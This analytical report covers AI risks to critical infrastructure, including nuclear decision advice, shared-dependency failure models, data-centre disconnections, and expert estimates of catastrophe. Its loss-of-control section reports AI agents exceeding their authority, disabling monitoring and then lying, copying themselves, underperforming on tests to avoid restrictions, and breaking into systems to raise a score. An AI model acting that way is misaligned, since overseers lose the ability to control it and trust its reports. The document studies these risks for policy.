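A broader agreement, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, had the support of nearly 60 countries by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It urges states to train people who use military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. It is not legally binding, and the final text omits an earlier version's commitment on human control of nuclear weapons.

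These commitments would rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but they put few limits on the advice given to the person who decides. The US wording goes further than the statement with China because it also covers actions that inform the decision. But a government could keep a human in the loop while that person relied entirely on a summary written by AI. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov could compare the satellite warning with ground radar, and none of these commitments guarantees today's decision-makers a second source. They also leave out AI advice on conventional attacks, which could lead to a nuclear crisis if they hit an adversary's warning or command systems.

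Outsiders cannot verify any of these promises. Legislators with access to classified information could ask which AI systems contribute to briefings on nuclear decisions, and whether the people being briefed can see the original evidence. They could also ask whether any exercise has deliberately included false AI advice, and how many participants noticed.

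## Models of shared dependence and cascading failure

A second sensor, reviewer or AI agent adds little protection if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Engineers have a simple way to calculate the lost protection, and it also applies to separate operators that buy from one supplier.

### How a shared cause defeats a backup

Suppose a water plant has two alarms for unsafe chlorine levels, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both alarms fail once in 10,000 times. Now suppose that 10% of each alarm's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a faulty update. Shared causes then disable both alarms 10 times in 10,000. The remaining failures are still independent and coincide about 0.8 times in 10,000, so both alarms fail about 10.8 times in 10,000, nearly eleven times as often as if all failures were independent.

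Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. If *q* is the chance that one safeguard fails and *β* is the share of its failures that have a common cause:

chance that both fail = *βq* + [(1 − *β*)*q*]²

Changing the invented figures shows which improvements are worth paying for:

| Arrangement | Times all alarms fail in 10,000 demands |
|---|---|
| Two alarms, no shared causes | 1.0 |
| Two alarms, 1% of failures shared | 2.0 |
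| Two alarms, 10% shared | 10.8 |
| Three alarms, 10% shared by all three | 10.0 |
| Two alarms, each half as likely to fail, 10% shared | 5.2 |
| Two alarms, 50% shared | 50.3 |

Adding a third copy of the same alarm reduces the risk very little. Making each alarm twice as reliable halves the risk, but reducing *β*, the share of failures with a shared cause, from 10% to 1% cuts it by more than four-fifths. Engineers can estimate *β* for pumps and valves from maintenance records. Nobody has comparable records for AI in infrastructure, so the 10% figure is only an illustration.

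### The same model, cloud provider or update

Suppose that each of the forty towns that bought the same dosing model has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more towns failing in the same year is less than one in 100 billion. If 10% of each town's failures come from a fault that hits every customer, all forty fail together about once in 1,000 years. Both cases average two plant failures every five years, but when all the plants fail together, neighbouring towns cannot lend staff and equipment as they could if only one had failed.

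Ordinary software has already failed in this way. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. A similar failure of a shared AI product is plausible because the mechanism does not depend on whether the software contains AI, but how often such failures would occur is unknown.

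The remedy depends on what the towns share. A supplier can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to two towns first and waiting a week. An outage at a shared cloud provider stops every town's model at once, but the operators notice. Releasing updates in stages would not help with a weakness in the model itself. Such a weakness may also be harder to spot than an outage, because an early heatwave could lead all forty copies to make the same plausible but wrong forecast on the same afternoon.

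Operators may also share dependencies without realising it, because two products with different brand names can rely on the same underlying model or cloud provider. Thapa and colleagues recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the components an AI system depends on. If the supplier is willing to disclose this list, a town could use it to check whether its backup is separate from its main system.

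### How a failure spreads between sectors

A shared fault affects many systems directly, whereas in a cascade one system's failure causes the next. Suppose a wrong switching decision cuts power to one district. Mobile phone masts run on batteries for a few hours and then shut down, so repair crews lose contact with the control room and take longer to restore power. The water company's pumps stop, but its tanks keep the taps running until the evening. Once the tanks are empty, customers far outside the district may lose access to their money if their bank's data centre needs mains water for cooling. Shops cannot take card payments without power and communications. Fuel suppliers that cannot take payment may stop delivering diesel to the generators that keep the remaining phone masts running, causing further communications failures.

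A battery, a tank or a stock of cash delays each step. If the power returns within two hours, most of the later steps never happen.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) built an influential mathematical model of this process in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, a paper in *Nature*. Their example was the Italian blackout of September 2003, in which power stations shut down, parts of a communications network failed as a result, and more power stations then shut down. The model rests on several assumptions:

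- There are two very large networks of equal size, such as power and communications.
- Every node (a power station or a communications hub, for instance) depends on exactly one node in the other network, and that node depends on it in return.
- A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.
- The first failures strike at random, and nobody repairs anything or switches to a backup.

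If the links within each network are also random, the result depends on two numbers: *p*, the share of nodes that survive the first failures, and *k*, the average number of links per node. The share still working when the cascade ends, *P*, satisfies

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

With an average of four links per node, a first failure that removes 38% of the nodes eventually leaves about 37% working, while one that removes 39% leaves practically none. The equation for a single network that depends on nothing else has no square, and the same 39% loss leaves about 54% of its nodes working. That network would collapse completely only after losing 75% of its nodes. Dependence between the two networks makes the collapse more sudden and causes it after a smaller loss. An operator who saw the system survive a 38% loss would have little warning that losing one more percentage point would make it collapse.

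These percentages are not forecasts for any real grid. The model overstates the risk to phone masts, which have batteries, and to the many water plants that have generators. It understates other risks because it assumes that targets are hit at random, which an attacker would not do, and because it represents only connections and not the overloading of surviving lines that spread the 2003 North American blackout. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) later found that the networks decline gradually instead of collapsing suddenly if few enough nodes depend on the other network. This supports installing batteries, hand-operated valves and other equipment that lets a site keep running alone.

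Neither paper is about AI. Thapa and colleagues argue that shared models and automated data flows can carry a failure along paths that maps of pipes and cables do not show, but they do not estimate how large such failures could be. Nobody has documented an AI error spreading across several sectors in this way, so the risk remains speculative.

### Data centres that leave the grid together

AI also affects the grid through the electricity that computing uses. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a high-voltage line in the part of Virginia served by Dominion Energy. *Incident Review*, published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in January 2025, reports that the line's controls then tried several times to reconnect it, producing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Protective equipment properly cleared each one in less than a tenth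 of a second, but each caused the local voltage to dip sharply.

Data centres switch to batteries or generators when the voltage dips, to keep their computers running. Many of the sites also had controls that counted the dips, typically switching to backup power after three within a minute and staying there until someone reconnected them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours. In total, customers' own equipment disconnected about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres.

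A sudden loss of demand leaves a grid with too much power, so its frequency and voltage rise. In 2024 neither reached a dangerous level, although operators had to bring the voltage down. NERC pointed out that engineers had planned the grid to survive large losses of generation but not simultaneous losses of demand on this scale.

A much larger event occurred in the same area two years later, on 22 July 2026. A mechanical failure took a line out of service, and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the surrounding region, reported that the switch raised the voltage, which then caused a second group drawing 1,099 MW to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's system fell by 3,779 MW, or 3.8%. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the grid had no significant reliability problems.

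The 2026 event combined a shared cause with a short cascade. The two groups of data centres affected one another through the voltage of the grid they shared. A map of dependencies would have shown no link between them, because the second group did not depend on the first. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in his own name, blames the industry for copying standard designs from site to site. He argues that no individual setting was wrong. Each building protected its own computers, as intended, and thousands of similar devices did so at the same time.

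This risk comes from the electricity demand of computing, whatever the computers are doing. Cryptocurrency mines have caused similar incidents. The public record does not show how much of the lost load was running AI. In May 2026 NERC asked grid planners, in *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), to find out what each site is used for, including AI training, so future investigators may be able to determine AI's share.

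Sudden disconnection by data centres is now a known risk. NERC counted two losses of more than 1,000 MW in 2025 and many of more than 100 MW, according to the American Public Power Association. Including the events of July 2024 and July 2026, there were at least four large losses in just over two years. Measurements of their size are still rough. Utility Dive gives NERC's figure for a February 2025 event as 1,800 MW, while PJM puts it at about 1,500 MW. The risk that such a disconnection will start a blackout is uncertain, because none has done so and nobody has published how large a loss it would take. The danger is likely to grow if nothing changes. PJM expects peak demand to rise by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, including 30,000 MW from data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

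### New rules for large loads

The NERC notice of May 2026 also reported that the companies running the grid generally lacked adequate procedures for dealing with large computing sites. It set out seven "essential actions", including better models of how each site behaves during a fault and recorders to capture what happens. Companies had to report their progress by August, but NERC could not penalise them for failing to take the actions.

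NERC's mandatory standards did not cover the data centres. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) proposed extending them to the largest ones. On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit standards by the end of the year because it wanted more certainty than NERC's voluntary timetable offered, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November.

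NERC's first set of standards has two gaps. PJM staff said in August that the standards would not specify how large a dip in voltage or frequency a data centre must withstand without disconnecting. Such disconnections caused these events. The staff expected NERC to address this in 2027, and PJM has since filed its own requirements. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the standards would also apply only to sites of 50 MW or more. NERC's earlier draft criteria for registering sites started at 20 MW. Thirty-one sites of 49 MW each would draw about as much power as the load the grid lost in July 2024, but the standards would cover none of them.

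Savalia writes that some sites need only new settings to stay connected through a dip, while others need design changes that would take years, and some existing equipment cannot do it at all. He also wants data centre companies to help write the settings, which would suit his employer, but he is candid about the industry's part in the problem.

### The interruption of June 2026

A supplier can also fail its customers by withdrawing a working product. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. that day. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

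The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round some of Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models could find the same flaws, but the company trained a new filter to block the technique. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Fortune (2026) confirms the restriction, quoting a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cleared a model for "certain trusted partners".

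Australians could still use Anthropic's other models after the episode, so the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to a parliamentary inquiry goes too far in claiming that it left Australia "without access to frontier AI capability". They had also had little time to come to rely on the two models they lost, which Anthropic had released only on 9 June. But a small group of trusted organisations had access to one of these, Mythos 5, as a tool for cyber defence, and lost it without notice. The same order against a model that utilities had used for a year could do far more harm.

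The interruption shows that withdrawal by order of a foreign government can happen, but the risk is uncertain because one brief case is not enough to establish how often it will happen.

### Second suppliers and domestic hosting

Australian officials raised the same danger in evidence to the inquiry in 2026. Chris Crozier, the defence department's chief AI and information officer, said the armed forces could not depend on offshore technology "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off", according to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing. He wanted the computers, software, data and decision-making all to be in Australia. Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the Australian Signals Directorate, said her agency's access to the most advanced models relied entirely on a digital connection with the United States. Neither was describing a case in which Australian forces had lost a system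 they needed.

Hosting a model in Australia would protect against a broken connection, but not necessarily against an order like the one in June, which applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". An American company might have had to switch off even a model it ran in a Sydney data centre. A model that the Australian government held and ran itself would be much harder to withdraw. However, Bradshaw also said that the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were "several leagues ahead" of their competitors', so full independence would probably mean using a weaker system.

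A weaker system can make a good backup if it fails for different reasons. In the earlier example, two identical alarms that each fail once in 100 times, with 10% of failures shared, fail together 10.8 times in 10,000. If the second alarm fails five times as often as the first but shares no causes with it, they fail together 5 times in 10,000. The independent backup would remain the better choice until it failed about once in nine times. This does not justify using the weaker system every day, because ordinary failures would then be five times as common.

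A second American supplier may be less independent than it appears. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so a customer that had switched between Anthropic and OpenAI could have faced restrictions at both.

Diversity also has drawbacks. An operator with two suppliers pays for two contracts and has to train staff on both systems. The operator may also be easier to attack. If an intruder has an independent 1% chance of compromising each system, and either system can send commands to the plant, the intruder has a nearly 2% chance of gaining control. A utility can avoid this added risk by limiting the backup system to giving advice, or by using a crew that can run the plant by hand as the backup.

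For a whole country the sums are much larger. The Australian Academy of Science proposes spending A$200 million a year for ten years on high-performance computing. If this prevented an interruption costing A$2 billion (an invented figure), it would pay for itself as insurance only if the yearly chance of such an interruption exceeded 10%. The academy expects other benefits, including better research, though it represents scientists who would use the computers. The computers alone would not give Australia a model as good as those it might lose. A government with less to spend could start by checking whether an older or smaller model under its own control could do well enough at the few defence and infrastructure tasks that cannot stop for 19 days.

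## Arguments and expert estimates about unprecedented disasters

A country can recover from a blackout or from 19 days without an AI model. Some researchers and officials also worry about much larger disasters, in which AI helps to disable several sectors at once, causes a nuclear war, or ends up controlling important systems against people's wishes. None of these has happened, so the evidence consists of arguments and expert opinion.

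Breaking such an argument into a chain of claims, all of which must hold for the disaster to happen, makes it easier to check. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes a similar approach. A link in the chain counts as observed if it has happened outside a laboratory, tested if researchers have produced it in a laboratory or simulation, and argued if it rests on reasoning alone. The three scenarios below are all speculative risks, because nobody has observed any of them from start to finish.

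Multiplying the probabilities of the links gives a probability for the whole chain only if someone can estimate each one. The chain may also leave out other routes to the same disaster.

### Attacks on several sectors at once

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps attackers get into the office networks of infrastructure operators | Observed | The Monterrey water utility |
| AI helps them reach industrial controls and cause physical effects | Tested | Booz Allen's laboratory; the Monterrey intruder failed |
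| They do this to many operators in several sectors at the same time | Argued | The July 2026 attacks hit water systems in at least seven states, but with no known help from AI |
| The failures spread from sector to sector | Tested in models | Network models of cascades, which do not include AI |
| Essential services stay off long enough to cause mass harm | Argued | No case |

The third link is the easiest to doubt. Water plants and power stations differ in their equipment, layout and safety devices, so an attack that works at one may fail at the next. Attackers who prepare many intrusions are also more likely to be caught. To illustrate with invented figures, if each of 50 intrusions had an independent 10% chance of early discovery, defenders would have a 99.5% chance of discovering at least one early. A government able to organise such an attack would also have to expect retaliation.

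The best reply is that AI reduces the work of adapting an attack to each site. Booz Allen's models reached the equipment without engineering documents. Plants with different owners may also be very similar if they share a supplier. One early discovery helps the other 49 victims only if the warning reaches them in time, and retaliation is a weak deterrent once two countries are at war. These points make the third link plausible, but nobody has shown that AI can coordinate attacks on this scale.

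Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND report for the US government, argue that whether a disruption becomes a global catastrophe depends less on AI than on weaknesses in infrastructure and in economic, social and governance systems, and on the connections between them. If so, batteries, water tanks and manual controls would reduce the danger however capable the attackers' models become.

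### Doubts about nuclear retaliation

Nuclear deterrence works only if a country that suffers a first strike can still hit back. Willis and colleagues warn that AI could help armed forces find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, or help attackers compromise the systems that control those weapons.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up the search for mobile military targets | Observed | Officials' accounts of the US war with Iran |
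| AI and better sensors can locate nearly all of a nuclear power's weapons at once | Argued | No public demonstration |
| Cyber operations can prevent the victim from ordering retaliation | Argued | No public demonstration |
| A government believes that a first strike would succeed, or fears that its rival believes this | Argued | No public case in which AI caused such a belief |
| In a crisis, that government attacks first or launches on a false warning | Tested, but weakly | War games in which language models played the leaders |

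A first strike would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons and its enemy has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, ten would survive, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 28,000. Even at 99% per weapon, the attacker would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. The defender can also move its weapons more often or build decoys. Iran was still attacking US forces in November 2026, after months of faster targeting.

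However, a leader could start a war by wrongly believing that a first strike would work. Willis and colleagues suggest that "exaggerated faith in its technology" might lead an aggressor to do this. A government that feared such an attack might also prepare to launch as soon as its sensors reported one. Several nuclear powers already keep weapons ready to launch within minutes of an order, so a false alarm like the one in 1983 could leave leaders very little time to question it.

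This is a strong reply, because a mistaken belief is much easier to produce than a perfect strike. But we lack evidence of how leaders would form such a belief, and most of the relevant intelligence is secret. Of the possibilities they rank, Willis and colleagues consider it least likely that a badly designed AI system would cause a nuclear detonation that nobody intended, and much more likely that AI would contribute to a human miscalculation. They give no numerical estimate for either.

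### Lasting loss of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, this can happen only if the systems are capable of undermining control, tend to use that capability harmfully, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how important the connected systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do.

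| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents exceed the authority people gave them | Observed | Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI |
| They hide this from the people monitoring them | Tested | Models that switched off simulated monitoring and then lied about it |
| They gain control of systems that a country depends on | Argued | Booz Allen's models moved machinery, but with a person approving their actions |
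| They keep running when people try to stop them | Tested in part | A model that copied itself, as it had been led to believe, to new servers |
| They do all this for long enough that people cannot recover control | Argued | No case |

The laboratory results have important qualifications. In the monitoring experiment, the researchers had told the model to pursue its goal "at all costs". In the copying experiment, researchers gave the model a chance to copy files presented as its own code and weights. In other tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

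Willis and colleagues found no compelling evidence that AI could take over from people within 30 years, and they regard accounts of such a takeover as thought exercises. They also ask what a highly capable AI would have to do to cause a global catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 partly support their doubts. AISI shut down its tests within an hour of noticing unusual traffic, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a better test score.

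Those who take the scenario seriously reply that tests may miss the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at recognising when someone is testing them. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Capabilities are also changing quickly. Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that agents could not yet operate independently for long periods. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents spent days breaking into Hugging Face without the company realising.

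That was still far from lasting control, since nothing suggests that OpenAI would have been unable to stop the agents if it had noticed them. But a 30-year forecast needs more support than a lack of compelling evidence in 2024. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists how to assess the risk of losing control as a subject that still needs research.

### What twenty years without a disaster can show

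It is tempting to take comfort from the fact that none of these disasters has happened. Statisticians can work out how much comfort is justified. If an event has a yearly probability *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. A useful approximation, the "rule of three", is to divide 3 by the number of years:

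| Comparable years without the event | Approximate 95% upper bound per year | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Twenty years without a disaster are therefore compatible with a yearly chance of almost zero to about 15%. At the exact bound of 14% a year, the chance of at least one disaster in the next ten years would be 78%. The bound marks the yearly chance above which 20 years without a disaster would have been very unlikely. It is not an estimate of the risk, which may be far lower.

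The nuclear record is longer but still leaves room for disagreement. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and those 81 years give an upper bound of about 3.7% on the annual chance of such use. Martin Hellman, a mathematician cited by Willis and colleagues, estimated the chance of nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range of 0.3% to 3%, and the record cannot exclude any part of that range.

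The calculation also requires the years to be comparable. Anthropic first described an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign in November 2025, so most of the past 20 years provide no information about attackers with such tools. If only one year is comparable, the exact upper bound is 95%, which is too high to be useful. Defences have changed too, so the true risk may have moved in either direction. Near misses can provide more information than another quiet year because they show which steps towards a disaster have already happened and what prevented the rest.

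### Why RAND gave no probability for AI

In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the homeland security secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of threats to human civilisation over the next 30 years. They commissioned RAND, which examined AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. For RAND's assessment, Willis and colleagues ran structured searches of research databases and summarised the unclassified literature, but ran no new experiments on AI.

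They concluded that AI mainly makes existing dangers worse, either because malicious people use it or because it fails in ways that are hard to detect and correct. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a framework for US policymakers, likewise warns that AI worsens existing risks, including large-scale cyberattacks and the spread of nuclear weapons. This is a sensible way to think about infrastructure, because AI has no physical effect of its own and the harm comes from a flooded street or a dead power line.

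Willis and colleagues gave no probability for an AI catastrophe. They called the likelihood "deeply uncertain", a term for cases in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are or how to value the outcomes. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling, and thought even a structured survey of experts would probably be inadequate for such a new risk. They also worried that giving each hazard a single number would obscure more than it revealed, because the evidence for asteroids is so different from the evidence for AI.

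They were reasonable to refuse to invent a number, but it is harder to defend their judgment that planning for response and recovery is inapplicable to AI because the routes to a catastrophe are so uncertain. For infrastructure, many preparations work whatever the cause. A hospital with fuel for its generators is better off in any blackout, whether a storm, a foreign attacker or an AI agent started it. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, include stronger critical infrastructure among the ways to absorb and recover from AI incidents.

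### How the International AI Safety Report reached its judgements

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for an international scientific report on AI, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gave technical feedback, but the writers decided the final content. The report makes no policy recommendations, and its contributors disagree on some points.

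Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks. They could not say whether AI had made attacks more frequent or severe overall, because better detection and other changes could explain the same trends. For example, they cited an 87% rise over one year in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations, but judged that AI's contribution to the broader growth in stolen data and passwords appeared limited. They wrote that nobody had reported AI carrying out a complete cyberattack without human help, but incidents in 2026 have made that statement out of date.

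The report describes experts' disagreement about loss of control without choosing a probability. Some experts consider human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report also contains forecasts of AI capabilities, prepared with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four scenarios for progress up to 2030. But a forecast that AI will complete longer tasks does not show how likely it is to cause a disaster.

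Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. How severe the dilemma is depends on the measure. A utility that buys batteries too early wastes some money, but a ban on a useful technology can be much harder to reverse.

### What experts have estimated

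Other researchers have asked experts to estimate the probability of an AI disaster. Willis and colleagues report a 2022 survey in which 559 machine learning researchers gave a median probability of 5% that the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. An identical survey of 352 researchers in 2016 produced the same figure, and a similar one of 296 in 2019 produced 2%. In another study, 80 participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. Only 32 of them had expertise in AI, and many had studied threats to human survival.

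The matching 5% figures come from different questions. The surveys of researchers set no date, while the other study covered only the period up to 2050. None of them included questions specifically about power, water or nuclear command. Machine learning researchers are experts on models, but they may know little about how long a city can manage without electricity.

Estimates for nuclear war, which experts have studied for much longer, also vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, and the superforecasters put it at 4%. They put the chance of human extinction through nuclear war at 0.55% and 0.074% respectively, a sevenfold difference. Hellman's 1% a year adds up to about 54% by 2100, but his figure covers any large-scale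 nuclear war, which might not cause a global catastrophe.

Past accuracy is of limited help in deciding which group's estimates to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, and nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100. Both groups in the institute's 2022 exercise thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did so in July 2025. Underestimating how fast AI would improve does not show that they also underestimated the chance of a disaster.

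### Why a median is not a frequency

The median of a set of expert estimates is the middle answer, and it does not show how much the experts disagree. If five experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, the median is 5%. It is also 5% for a group that nearly agrees, with answers of 4%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 6%. The choice of summary can also affect a decision. The first group's average is about 15%, so a safeguard that is worth buying only when the yearly chance of disaster is above 10% would be justified using the average but not the median.

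The median estimate from a survey of 559 researchers summarises their opinions and is not a frequency measured by counting disasters. Many of the respondents have probably read the same papers, so their estimates may not be independent. A survey ten times as large would measure researchers' beliefs more precisely but would not make those beliefs more accurate.

Experts can be more useful when the question is closer to what they know. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US specialists in AI technology and policy which legal and policy measures seemed most promising for reducing the risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The method helps reveal the reasons for disagreement, but the panel was small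 and agreement among its members would not prove them right.

The lack of a historical frequency for AI disasters does not mean that AI is safe. Willis and colleagues warn more generally against mistaking low confidence in an estimate for a low probability. No modern human has seen a supervolcanic eruption, but they could estimate the yearly chance of one at about 1 in 15,000 because geologists have identified 47 in the rocks. AI has no such record because it is new, so the missing record does not show that AI disasters are rare.

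## What auditors and parliamentary committees have found

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the nine US departments and agencies that oversee critical infrastructure to report on the AI risks in each sector within 90 days, and every year after that. By January 2024 they had produced 17 assessments, covering all 16 sectors and one subsector. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined all 17 and published its findings in December 2024.

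### GAO's audit of 17 risk assessments

GAO took six activities from federal guidance on assessing risk and checked whether each assessment had carried them out in full.

| What GAO looked for | Done in full | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A documented method, including sources and assumptions | 15 of 17 | Two were incomplete |
| Present or possible uses of AI in the sector | 17 of 17 | Nothing |
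| Potential risks, with threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 of 17 | Only one gave likelihoods; another did not address risks at all |
| The level of risk, combining likelihood and impact | 0 of 17 | None measured both |
| Safeguards | 16 of 17 | One named none |
| A match between safeguards and risks | 0 of 17 | Seven did this in part and ten not at all |

Many of the gaps follow from the missing likelihoods. An agency that leaves out likelihood cannot calculate the level of risk, so it is hard to tell which safeguard deals with the most serious danger. Suppose an assessment of the water sector lists two dangers, a dosing model that drifts and a deceptive message that gets an employee to reveal a password. It also lists two safeguards, an independent chlorine sensor and staff training. The assessment would not help a utility that could afford only one safeguard choose between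 them. The agencies had much less trouble identifying benefits, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) counted more than 150 beneficial uses of AI in the same documents.

The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, the pace of change in AI and a lack of data. GAO also blamed DHS's guidance. Most agencies said they had followed a DHS template that did not ask for likelihoods, levels of risk or safeguards matched to risks, so an agency that completed it perfectly would still have failed three of GAO's six tests. This is a reasonable defence of the agencies, although one of them gave likelihoods anyway.

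The lack of data will be harder to fix than the deadline or the template. CISA officials told GAO that there was little historical data on AI in the sectors and that this might continue. A revised template in August 2024 suggested percentages or rankings, but GAO judged that it still did not fully cover likelihood. GAO tests whether an assessment includes a likelihood, but not whether evidence supports the figure. An agency could have met this test by writing "5%" without any basis, which would be worse than admitting that nobody had counted the incidents.

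DHS accepted GAO's only recommendation, to fix the guidance quickly and share it with every agency, and promised to finish by 31 March 2025. In February 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with completion expected by 31 March 2027, two years later than DHS had promised. DHS said that an executive order of March 2025 had paused the wider infrastructure policy for a review. It expected final guidance in June 2026, but the agencies would then need more time to plan and carry out the work.

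The future of the assessments is even less certain. The second round was due at the end of January 2025, but President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January. GAO did not report in its update whether the agencies completed that round.

GAO had better access to government records than most parliamentary committees do. It began the audit on its own authority, and federal law entitles it to most agency records, with exceptions for some intelligence work. It had less power over private companies, and sent a questionnaire to the councils that represent them. GAO withheld the names of the sectors because the assessments might contain sensitive information, so readers cannot tell whether the assessment that did not address risks was about nuclear reactors or shopping centres. Legislators could ask GAO for the names in private.

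### Australia's inquiry

Both houses of Australia's parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026, as Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) report in *From patchwork to playbook*, a law firm's briefing. The opposition had proposed it. The committee would cover national security, productivity, living standards, control over data and the adequacy of existing laws, according to the Liberal Party of Australia's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*.

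A petition on the campaign site GetUp complained that the committee had given the public only 16 working days, until 14 September, to make submissions on its 14 terms of reference. Five days after the deadline, the prime minister's office learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare statistics portal. The committee later cited the breach as a reason for new safeguards, but most people who made submissions by the deadline could not have known about it.

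The hearings were just as broad. The committee took evidence from industry, unions, researchers and ordinary Australians, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer answered questions about the breach, and defence and intelligence officials warned of dependence on American models. Sally-Ann Williams argued for a levy on AI companies and data centres, both before the committee and in the Australian Academy of Science's *Data centres alone won't make Australia an AI nation*. Ed Santow, of the University of Technology Sydney, told members that AI was increasing the surveillance of workers, according to Information Age's *AI 'supercharging' surveillance of Australian workers*. The committee finished in about three months, roughly a week for each term of reference.

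#### The October letter

The committee sent early advice to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also recommended that companies give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, and that the government immediately review how it protects its own data.

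The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports accusations that the government vetted the AI inquiry's letter, and one senator's worry about interference. The government later cited the letter in support of its own plans, but if ministers influenced the text, it is weaker evidence of what the committee thought.

The government announced those plans on 10 November. It promised mandatory standards for companies that develop the most advanced models, with independent evaluation, rapid reporting of incidents and a new regulator. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* says companies would have to report "misaligned behavior" as well as security incidents, but the government had not yet set out the penalties. Information Age expects legislation in 2027.

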